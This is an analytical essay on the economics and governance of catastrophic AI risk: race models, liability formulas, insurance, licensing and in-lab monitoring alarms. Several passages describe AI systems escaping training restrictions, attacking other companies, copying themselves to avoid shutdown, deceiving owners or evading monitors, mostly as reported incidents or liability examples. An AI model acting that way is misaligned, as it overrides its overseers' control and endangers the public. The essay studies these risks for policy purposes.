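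Jones's table suggests a better way to judge the objection. Everyone in the model faces the same danger and gets the same benefits, so the planner's limits are roughly those of one selfish person with an average income. With γ at 2, that person would accept a risk of 4.9 per cent for the benefits everybody gets. Adding an unlimited private fortune would raise the acceptable risk only to 7.1 per cent. A researcher who already spends ten times as much as the average American has even less use for more money, so the same formula gives a limit of about 0.7 per cent, well below the planner's.

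If these assumptions about money are right, the objection is strong. A team that understood the danger wouldn't accept a 60 per cent risk, or even 10 per cent, for $100 billion. It might still accept half a per cent, which means 40 million deaths on average. The invented example implies that this risk is far too high for society. And if γ is close to 1, money keeps enough of its appeal for a private fortune to raise the limit from 35 per cent to as much as 93 per cent.

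### If success means a much longer life

Money isn't the only thing that a superintelligence might offer its makers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building one to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today is going to die of something. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could cure ageing and keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy when

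(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

On these assumptions, people might go ahead because they want to live as long as possible, and most of the people they endangered would have the same reason to let them. The old and the sick have the least to lose by hurrying. A founder with a year to live could sensibly accept a risk that would be foolish for a 25-year-old colleague. Bostrom adds that those who launch successfully might get "disproportionate profits and glory".

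However, life expectancy gives strange results at these extremes. A 96 per cent chance that everyone dies at once, with a 4 per cent chance of 1,400 years, raises the average from 40 years to 56, but almost nobody would choose it. Bostrom concedes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that might double the time they have left, and the paper's later models allow for this. The paper also deliberately leaves out future generations and doesn't claim to settle what governments should do. Even so, Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances and reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing ahead.

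The comparison so far has been between launching now and never launching, but the team could also wait. Suppose that a year of safety work would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5. On Bostrom's assumptions, the delay would be worthwhile, because launching now gives each person an average of 1,260 years of life and waiting gives about 1,298, even though some people will die during that year.

The five percentage points are worth $7.5 billion to the team. If a year's delay costs the team $10 billion in wages, idle computers and late revenue, and it cares only about profit, it will launch now even if it has no rival. I think this is the most robust form of the externality argument, because it doesn't require outsiders to oppose superintelligence.

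### The comparison with a laboratory leak

Medical research is a closer comparison than pollution, because it also carries a small chance of terrible harm that would fall mostly on outsiders. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh lists the escape of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory as one route to a catastrophic pandemic. Neither the laboratory nor the AI team could pay for the disaster it might cause. The laboratory's staff would also be among the first people in danger, but governments impose safety rules rather than rely on the staff's fear of infection.

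A leaked virus would give people more time to respond than a fast takeoff. An epidemic takes weeks or months to spread, and in that time people can test, isolate the sick and work on a vaccine. Unlike a hostile superintelligence, a virus doesn't look for ways around a quarantine. Leigh also notes that no known disease combines the worst levels of deadliness, contagiousness and resistance to treatment, so most leaks would fall far short of causing extinction.

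A laboratory that studies a virus also has less reason to hurry than the AI team does. It rarely expects to make $100 billion from one experiment, and if its work leads to a vaccine, most of the benefit goes to patients. The laboratory usually knows what it is handling, whereas the AI team may not find out what its system can do until Sunday.

### When the team is simply wrong

Suppose the team's members are healthy, want to go on living, and would gain nothing from success that could make up for a 10 per cent chance of death. If they still run an experiment with that chance of killing them, they have probably misjudged the risk.

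In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people too often assume an irresistible economic force is pushing them towards dangerous AI. If an AI would probably kill the people who built it, they have no more reason to build it than to eat sand. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty because nearly everyone knows it's a bad idea. People might still build such an AI by mistake, but good information could be enough to stop them. Grace allows that some people may have unusual values, and that some builders may care more about a chance at scientific success than about a disaster some years away.

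Grace also points out that people have held back from very valuable technologies. Biologists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, and countries with little else in common have barely pursued human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. The vaccine ban shows that caution can do great harm, but it's also hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can slow down a valuable technology.

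A fine does little to deter a team that greatly underestimates the risk. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent, the team thinks it is one in a million, and the law makes the team liable for the full $8,000 trillion. The team would expect to pay $8 billion on average, so it would still go ahead for $100 billion. In practice it could pay only the $50 billion it owns, so its expected fine would be just $50,000.

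A tax of more than $100 billion, payable before the experiment, would stop the team whatever it believed. But the government would have to know about the experiment and judge the risk better than the team did. If it shared the team's mistake, it would set the tax far too low.

Grace's remedy is to persuade people, and in 2022 she guessed that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI laboratories would noticeably slow AI development. That looks optimistic now. Jones lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the experts who have warned that AI could be catastrophic, and all three companies have kept building it. Their leaders may think the risk is small enough to accept, that the benefits justify it, or that a less careful rival would take their place. As Grace observed, people can also agree with a warning without changing what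 they do.

Incentives can also lead to mistakes. A team that stands to make $100 billion has a motive to believe a reassuring estimate of the risk, and little financial reason to check it. Suppose an independent study would cost $2 billion and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a flaw that the team could fix, cutting the risk by ten percentage points. On average, the study cuts the risk by one percentage point, which is worth about $80 trillion to everyone but only $1.5 billion to the team, so a team that looked only at its profits wouldn't pay for it.

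## One careless team or a race among many

The speed of a takeoff affects how many people have a say in it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander expects a fast takeoff to leave complete control with whoever has the first transformative AI. He expects a slow one to depend mostly on political and economic competition among many companies and governments, with "no real locus of control". One might conclude that a weekend takeoff would be one team's failure, while everyone would share responsibility for a ten-year takeoff.

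But Alexander is describing who controls a takeoff once it has started, and the team has to decide whether to go ahead before that. The team might have a rival seven days behind, as in Yudkowsky's sketch, and that rival might be its only reason for not waiting. In that case, a race would have caused a takeoff involving only one team.

The failure is local only if the team would still run the experiment on Friday, with the same precautions, if it had no rivals. The heads of two leading AI companies have more or less said that they would act differently without rivals. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.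 In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

If the companies mean what they say, these answers suggest a race. But a company risks little by saying it would stop if everyone else did, and a general pause would also protect the leaders' position. The companies also don't say how long they would wait. A company that would pause for six months without rivals, when outsiders would want six years, has both problems.

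### How far a lone firm would go

The model in *Racing to Ruin* can separate the effects of one team's carelessness from those of a race. Two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each step forward raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's, but also risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. A firm gains from another step if the percentage rise in its profits is larger than the added chance of disaster.

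Fudenberg and Koh prove that the leading firm always goes at least as far as it would if its rival had stayed at the start. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the leader also goes no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was about to stop.

The more a firm's profits depend on being ahead, the more risk rivalry adds. In one example, the firm with better technology gets a larger share of the market. With illustrative figures from the paper, the formulas imply that a firm whose profits didn't depend on its rival would accept a 22 per cent total risk of disaster, while two evenly matched rivals would accept 78 per cent. In another example, better technology only makes production cheaper, and competition raises the total risk from 23 per cent to 25 per cent.

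These firms count only their own lost profits, so even a 22 per cent risk could be far too high for everyone else. Roughly, the first 22 percentage points of risk are a local market failure, and the race adds the other 56. The weekend scenario is closer to the market-share example because the team that finishes first takes almost everything.

### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an earlier model in which teams can gain speed by giving up safety. It uses five quantities:

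- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* (mu) measures how much capability matters compared with cutting safety.
- *s* is a team's level of safety, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

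Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ on average. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes disaster more likely, at an average cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

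s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if µ is at least en. At that level of safety, no team can do better by changing its own precautions alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
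|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of rivals' capabilities. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety until competing is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety falls to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

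There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. If both µ and e are low, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

A team with no rivals would choose complete safety in this model, because it would win anyway and safety would only slow it down. Since the model leaves out careless teams, it can't be evidence that races matter more than careless teams do. In reality, precautions also cost money, and a team might refuse to pay for them even if it had no rivals.

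There is some evidence that people behave as race models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people who were behind in a simplified AI race were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, so their appetite for risk wasn't the only influence. The game lacked the stakes of a real AI race, but the results suggest that the team in second place may be the more dangerous one.

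### Racing for a prize not worth having

Katja Grace's comparison with eating sand assumes that people won't build an AI that is bad for them. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show how competition could lead them to build one anyway. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

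In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explains that firms would suffer from a disaster whether or not they had taken part, so they might as well try to win. Suppose whoever builds AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, which would cost each firm 1,000, while success is worth 100 to the firm that achieves it. A lone firm would lose 120 on average, so it wouldn't build. If a rival will build anyway, the firm expects to lose 200 by staying out, but only 160 by joining with an even chance of winning.

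That reasoning holds only if the firm's entry doesn't make the race much more dangerous. If its entry raised the risk from 20 per cent to 25, it would expect to lose about 213 by joining and would do better to stay out. In a crowded race, each firm can more easily believe that its entry makes no difference.

Competition can cause harm even when the firms' combined interests match society's. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early even if the date that maximises their joint profits would be a good one. This is more likely if their technologies are similar. Firms can also release too late because they wait to learn from rivals' experiments. A single owner of all the firms would avoid the premature release, so it is a coordination failure rather than a local one.

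### Five well-meaning teams

Several teams can be more dangerous than one even if nobody is racing or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants what is best for all and acts on an independent estimate of whether the step would do good. If the step is harmful, one overoptimistic member is enough to cause the harm.

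Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so, reportedly believing that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

If each of N teams has a chance p of wrongly judging the weekend experiment safe, the chance that at least one of them runs it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each team independently has a 5 per cent chance of running the experiment, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent for five teams and 64 per cent for twenty. If four of the five teams disappeared, the remaining team would behave exactly as before, so the teams aren't racing. But the chance that the experiment takes place would fall from about 23 per cent to 5 per cent.

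The calculation assumes that the teams' errors are independent. AI companies read the same papers, hire one another's staff and use similar tests, so they may share blind spots. If they always made the same mistakes, five teams would be no more likely than one to run the experiment.

A team can correct for the curse by asking what it would mean if it were the only one in favour. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a team on its own should act if it estimates that the benefits exceed the harms, but a team that is one of four should act only if its estimate of the net benefit is above zero by at least the typical size of an error. Teams could also agree to follow a majority vote. Three of the five would then have to be wrong at once, and the chance of that is about 1 in 860.

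Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied the majority have often done good, and cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. But they say people may remember such successes better than the failures. The weekend experiment also differs from a leak because one failure could outweigh any number of successes.

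### When an agreement could hold

People who think an AI race is unstoppable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Each side therefore has a reason to break any agreement to stop. In a stag hunt, each side wants to stop if the other stops, but to carry on if the other carries on. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A hunter who doubts the other's commitment will go after a rabbit instead.

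*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the answer depends on the chance of disaster. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a side, losing to a rival's AI costs it 10, and a disaster costs each side 90. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. One side's average results are:

| Who builds | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
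| Neither side | 0 | 0 |
| Only this side | +5 | −10 |
| Only the rival | −14 | −26 |
| Both sides | −4.5 | −18 |

If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent, each side does better by building whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, each side prefers to stop if its rival stops, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes at 10 per cent, the value of p at which 10(1 − p) = 90p, where p is the chance of disaster. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers fit a stag hunt.

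The threshold depends on how bad people think a disaster would be. If a disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the risk would have to exceed 50 per cent for an agreement to hold. Leaders who hoped that superintelligence would give them centuries of extra life might set the threshold even higher. The two sides might also disagree about the risk. If one thinks it is 5 per cent and the other thinks it is 20, the optimist builds regardless, and the pessimist's best response is to build too.

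The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's objection that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, which would make any agreement unstable. In this model, the penalty for losing doesn't affect the 10 per cent threshold, but it does affect how confident a side must be that its rival will stop. At a 20 per cent risk, a side should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop. If the penalty for losing is 20 instead of 10, the minimum rises to 55 per cent.

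In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also treat a race between states as a problem of trust. They argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. So a government that believes in the weekend scenario because of the military advantage it promises also has good reason to believe in the danger of losing control.

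Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for one state to be ahead and assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning and how bad the states think a loss of control would be. If both consider that loss bad enough, each stops whatever the other does. If they fear defeat more, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these cases, both may stop if they trust each other, or the leader may stop while the other state keeps going, hoping to overtake it.

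Critics of a moratorium worry about that last case. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, which argued that an American pause would give China an enormous advantage and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This is a strong objection to the United States pausing alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that both countries can verify.

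### What rivals need to know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, more knowledge usually makes the race worse, whereas in the models from 2026 transparency mostly helps. These results concern different kinds of knowledge. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once and can't slow down in response to one another. When teams can respond, one that sees its rival has stopped can stop too.

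Fudenberg and Koh study a case in which each firm would rather stop if its rival did, but isn't sure that the rival is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, both firms keep racing until disaster strikes. If trust is intermediate, they might stop immediately or never stop. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes it less risky for a firm to stop first, but it also tempts each firm to wait until the other has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can therefore ruin an agreement that would have worked with slower news, though the agreement works again if the news is fast enough.

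In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the two firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, purely to protect its own profits. At levels of danger in between, either racing or pausing can sustain itself.

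Firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheated could build a larger lead before its rival noticed. AI companies already use models privately for months before releasing them. In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark of Anthropic concludes that companies need to share information about their progress and let others verify it, much as countries did in nuclear arms control.

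Neither kind of transparency would do much to restrain a team that had no rivals. Public knowledge of its plans could help outsiders object, but the team wouldn't slow down just because it could see that nobody was competing with it.

### Markets, governments and gradual competition

Some critics doubt there is much of a market failure to explain. Hanson compares a rogue AI to a coup by a firm's managers, and expects law, competition and reputation to restrain AIs much as they restrain people. That expectation is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, since customers can leave and courts can award damages, but not for a system that could outgrow the rest of the world in a weekend.

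Others blame governments more than companies. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 a commission advising the United States Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If a government ordered the weekend experiment for military reasons, "market failure" would be the wrong term, but the externality would remain. The government would be risking the lives of foreigners who had no vote, and probably of citizens who knew nothing about the experiment.

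Government action against the danger could also backfire. The Civitas Institute argues that heavy regulation would freeze the market and keep developers using established designs, even if newer ones would be safer. It compares this with drug regulation, which it blames for shutting out new competitors. Other critics say slowing AI down would mainly protect the leading companies.

The leading companies' support for regulation doesn't settle whether those critics are right. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules to relieve the pressure to cut safety. A company trying to escape a race and a company trying to keep out competitors could therefore ask for the same law. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when there are few firms, limiting each firm's resources can raise the risk because it leaves each firm less to spend on safety.

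Gradual competition could be more dangerous than a single fast takeoff. Alexander notes that a sufficiently clever team with sole control could do everything right without persuading a government. With many competitors, each has to be careful for years. If twenty companies each ran an independent 1 per cent risk of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster within ten years would be 87 per cent.

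That calculation treats the risk as constant and every disaster as final, whereas a gradual takeoff would give people time to learn from mistakes with weaker systems. But competition among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people once the AIs became powerful. Europe's colonial powers conquered much of the world even though they often fought one another.

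## Liability, insurance and advance limits on experiments

A government could restrain the weekend team by making it pay for any harm its AI does, or by setting conditions it must meet before the experiment starts. Nobody could sue the team after human extinction, so Hanson, who doubts that the weekend scenario will happen, proposed in *Foom Liability* that courts charge AI owners heavily for smaller accidents that resemble such a disaster.

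### Hanson's formula

Hanson wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it isn't. It starts from strict liability, which makes people pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were. A driver in an ordinary car accident has to pay only if he or she wasn't careful enough, but strict liability applies to someone who uses dynamite or keeps a pet tiger, because courts find it hard to judge how much care is enough for those activities. Hanson thinks courts would have the same difficulty with self-improving AI.

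The owner of an AI that did harm would pay

D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed amount above zero, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is the number of warning features, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

- The AI was improving itself.
- It acted as an agent.
- It could do a wide range of tasks.
- It deceived people on purpose.
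- Its values changed greatly.
- It fought its owners for control of itself.
- It stole property from people other than its owners.
- Its owners monitored it negligently.

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 2. If an AI does $40 million of damage and five of the features contributed, its owner owes $50 million × 32, or $1.6 billion. With none of the features the bill would be $50 million, and with all eight it would be $12.8 billion. M matters when a frightening accident does little damage. If the same AI had done only $100,000 of damage, its owner would still owe $323 million, compared with $3.2 million without M.

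Hanson would also make owners carry insurance if they might do more harm than they could pay for. He later added that the victims shouldn't receive the whole sum, presumably because they would then gain enormously from an accident.

The scheme depends on near misses, which Hanson expects to be much more common than the disaster itself. Better monitoring makes both less likely, so a company that tries to avoid paying for near misses also reduces the risk of extinction. In the earlier invented example, the team had no financial reason to spend $2 billion on a measure that cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point, because the cut was worth only $1.5 billion to it. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as disasters and the measure reduces both in the same proportion, so it also cuts the chance of a near miss by ten percentage points. If each near miss costs the team $12.8 billion,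 the measure saves another $1.28 billion on average and is worth buying. If each costs only $1.6 billion, the extra saving is $160 million, and the total benefit is still less than the $2 billion price.

The choice of M and F matters a great deal, and Hanson left it open. The scheme also has a gap, because it covers a near miss only if somebody is hurt. If an AI tried to escape and failed without harming anyone, its owners would pay nothing, even though the attempt might be the best warning they ever got.

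Yudkowsky disagrees with Hanson about almost everything else in the scenario, but he wrote that he "could see it actually helping" if governments enforced the scheme worldwide.

### Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, raises the same difficulty in episode 28 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He explains that ordinary damages, which compensate victims for what they lost, can't deter the worst disasters. Even if people survive, the courts may have stopped working or the company may be bankrupt. Insurance doesn't solve this because, according to Weil, policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, which covers 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life.

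Weil would therefore add punitive damages for smaller accidents, depending on how much worse they could have been. In an example much like one of Weil's, a company releases a system with a 0.01 per cent risk of causing a million deaths and a 0.0001 per cent risk of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000, for a total of $81 billion at $10 million a life. The company will never pay this after a catastrophe, so it has to pay after smaller accidents that leave it solvent.

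If one release in ten led to an accident that a court could deal with, the company would have to pay $810 billion per accident to bear the full cost of the risk. A company with a $10 billion insurance policy and few other assets could pay just over 1 per cent of that. Weil assumed in his paper that insurers might cover up to $1 trillion, but he calls the true limit an open question.

The punitive part of the damages would also depend on whether preventing the accident would have helped prevent a catastrophe. If a chatbot gave bad medical advice, the punitive part would be small, because correcting that advice would do little to stop an AI takeover. It would be larger if an AI copied itself to a stranger's computer to avoid being switched off, because the measures that would have stopped it might also stop something much worse.

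Weil thinks Hanson's formula is too arbitrary. It gives all eight features the same weight, and many of them aren't simply present or absent. AI companies already use AI to improve AI, so a jury could reasonably decide either way whether a given system was "improving itself". In the $1.6 billion example, one more feature would raise the bill to $3.2 billion. Hanson chose a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil expects them to need a lot of it.

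Weil's own formula follows the risk more closely, but jurors would have to estimate that risk from conflicting expert testimony. Weil doesn't think their estimates need to be accurate, as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low. A company decides how careful to be before any trial, so its precautions depend on what it expects to pay on average.

American law would have to change for either scheme to work. Victims usually have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and not building the system doesn't count as one. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how large they can be compared with the harm. In Hanson's $1.6 billion example, the punitive part is 39 times the harm. Judges could make some of these changes case by case, but Weil thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A fast takeoff would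 also leave companies no time to learn from early cases what to expect.

### What an insurer would charge for

The blogger Peter McCluskey has proposed requiring the most ambitious AI laboratories worldwide to carry insurance against something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. McCluskey guesses that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive to avoid extinction, but isn't very worried that a company like DeepMind would knowingly accept a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. McCluskey worries more about an overconfident laboratory that wants to train a dangerous system. In this example, the insurer thinks the system has a 5 per cent chance of starting a minor war, while McCluskey thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The insurer might refuse to cover the project because of the risk of war, and that refusal would also avert the risk of extinction.

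An insurer has no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Only the risk of smaller disasters can raise the premium. If a new design raised the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 10 per cent without making lesser accidents more likely, the fair price of the policy wouldn't rise.

Even a correctly priced policy may not stop the team. If an insurer sells it $10 billion of cover and puts the chance of paying the full amount at 5 per cent, the policy costs at least $500 million. A team that expects to make $100 billion will pay that. Insurance stops the experiment only if insurers refuse to sell or charge many billions. McCluskey hopes they would at first ask more than $10 billion from even the most reputable laboratories. After the laboratories had reduced some important risks, insurers would sell a policy for $5 billion a year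 later and several for $3 billion six months after that.

McCluskey gives this hopeful outcome only a 10 per cent chance, even if countries agree to require the insurance. He thinks the most likely outcome, at 55 per cent, is a leaky ban. Lawmakers would struggle to define which software is risky enough to need insurance, much as they struggled to apply taxi and hotel rules to Uber and Airbnb. The rule might give safety researchers one to five more years, but more reckless developers might build the first dangerous system. He gives a 20 per cent chance that companies would pay for the insurance and carry on, and a 5 per cent chance that insurance would produce an important safety benefit, which he considers a great deal given how serious he thinks the danger is.

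Weil would combine insurance with licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover, and the company would have to persuade an insurer to sell it a policy it could afford. The insurer, which would stand to lose money from an accident, would therefore have a say in whether the project went ahead.

### Near misses in a fast takeoff

A takeoff that lasts 60 hours is the hardest test for these schemes. If the first AI that tries to escape is strong enough to succeed, courts will have no near misses to punish. The threat of a penalty can still work, because the team decides how careful to be before the weekend starts. For that, the law must already exist and the team must believe that a near miss is reasonably likely.

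An overconfident team will underestimate the penalty it can expect to pay. If it thinks the chance of disaster is one in a million and the chance of a near miss is ten times higher, it will expect a $12.8 billion penalty for a near miss to cost it $128,000 on average.

The events of 2026 make near misses more plausible. Since OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, companies have reported other incidents in which AI agents went beyond what anyone had asked of them. With the figures used above, if a court valued the losses from such an attack at $1 million and counted three of Hanson's features, the owner would owe $88 million. A bill that large might lead an overconfident company to revise its opinion of the risk. But these incidents involve the present kind of AI. If Byrnes is right that a much more powerful kind could appear suddenly, its developers might get no warning.

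Companies might also hide their near misses, and higher damages give them more reason to. Hanson and Weil would both raise damages to make up for harms that escape punishment. If courts catch half of all near misses, for example, they could double the damages for each one they catch. This restores the average amount companies pay per near miss, but it also doubles what they save by hiding one. Courts therefore need company employees to be able to report near misses safely, and companies need to face a separate penalty for concealment.

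Developers could also escape by moving abroad. Yudkowsky praised Hanson's scheme on the condition that it be enforced worldwide, and McCluskey warns that some countries might let dubious insurers sell policies that would never pay. Moving would be a harder way out for large companies, because a government can demand insurance from anyone who sells AI to its citizens. But that requirement wouldn't affect a team that runs its experiment over a weekend, before it has anything to sell.

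Insurers would also have to guess their prices, since they have no past intelligence explosions to base them on. Weil accepts that liability would be hard to apply when experts disagree so much about the risk, but argues that regulation is harder still. A court or an insurer only has to judge how large the danger is, while a regulator writing safety rules also has to know what would reduce it. An insurer might guess badly, but it loses money if it sets the price too low.

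Weil admits that no liability scheme would help if a system looked safe to everyone who examined it and then killed them all. He doesn't think any policy short of a ban on such systems would help either.

### Permission before the experiment

Governments already restrict some powerful models, but mainly when companies want to release them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. The weekend team's system becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, before any release, so a licence has to cover the experiment itself. Weil's scheme could do this by requiring insurance for training as well as release, based on the capabilities the company expects the new system to have.

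A licence helps guard against honest mistakes because a second person has to make the same mistake before a dangerous experiment can go ahead. In the earlier example of five well-meaning teams, there was about a 23 per cent chance that at least one would run the experiment. Suppose each team also has to convince an examiner who wrongly approves one dangerous experiment in twenty. If the examiner's errors are unrelated to the teams', the chance falls to about 1 per cent. It falls much less if the examiner relies on the same tests and reads the same papers as the teams.

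An examiner needs documents to review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI treats safety cases as a goal and doubts that those for AI can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

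A rule could also slow self-improvement directly by requiring an outside test after each round. Four five-hour rounds would fit into a weekend, but with a two-week test after each, they would take about eight weeks. The system might still become dangerous in a single round, but the developers would have to show each result to outside testers before using it to build the next one.

Reporting requirements, such as the one Ord suggested for generation times, are weaker than the other rules but could make them work. Once a fast takeoff has started, though, a monthly report is useless, and only an alarm inside the laboratory would be quick enough.

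OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such an alarm. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. If it detects a suspected serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop the work. A system that doubled in ability every three hours, as in the earlier example, would become 26 per cent more capable in that hour. Staff could therefore stop even a weekend takeoff near its start, if the alarm worked and the AI hadn't learned to avoid setting it off. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models being watched, so a team in a hurry might prefer to go without it.

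### Limits on ability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on AI systems as well as on experiments. They write that companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit.

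One proposal is to measure ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could miss much of the progress that matters, such as gains from the later reinforcement learning that helped put o3 far ahead of GPT-4o. A weekend of further training could therefore make a system much more dangerous while keeping it within a perplexity limit.

In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without these details, the proposal depends on each company's willingness to stop itself.

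### A company that stopped itself

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got past restrictions that should have kept it off the public internet during training. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause ended on 1 October.

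Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this pause was OpenAI's second in three months and that the company expects to need more. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Anthropic also paused some work after incidents of its own, but it had resumed most of it under new safeguards by the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

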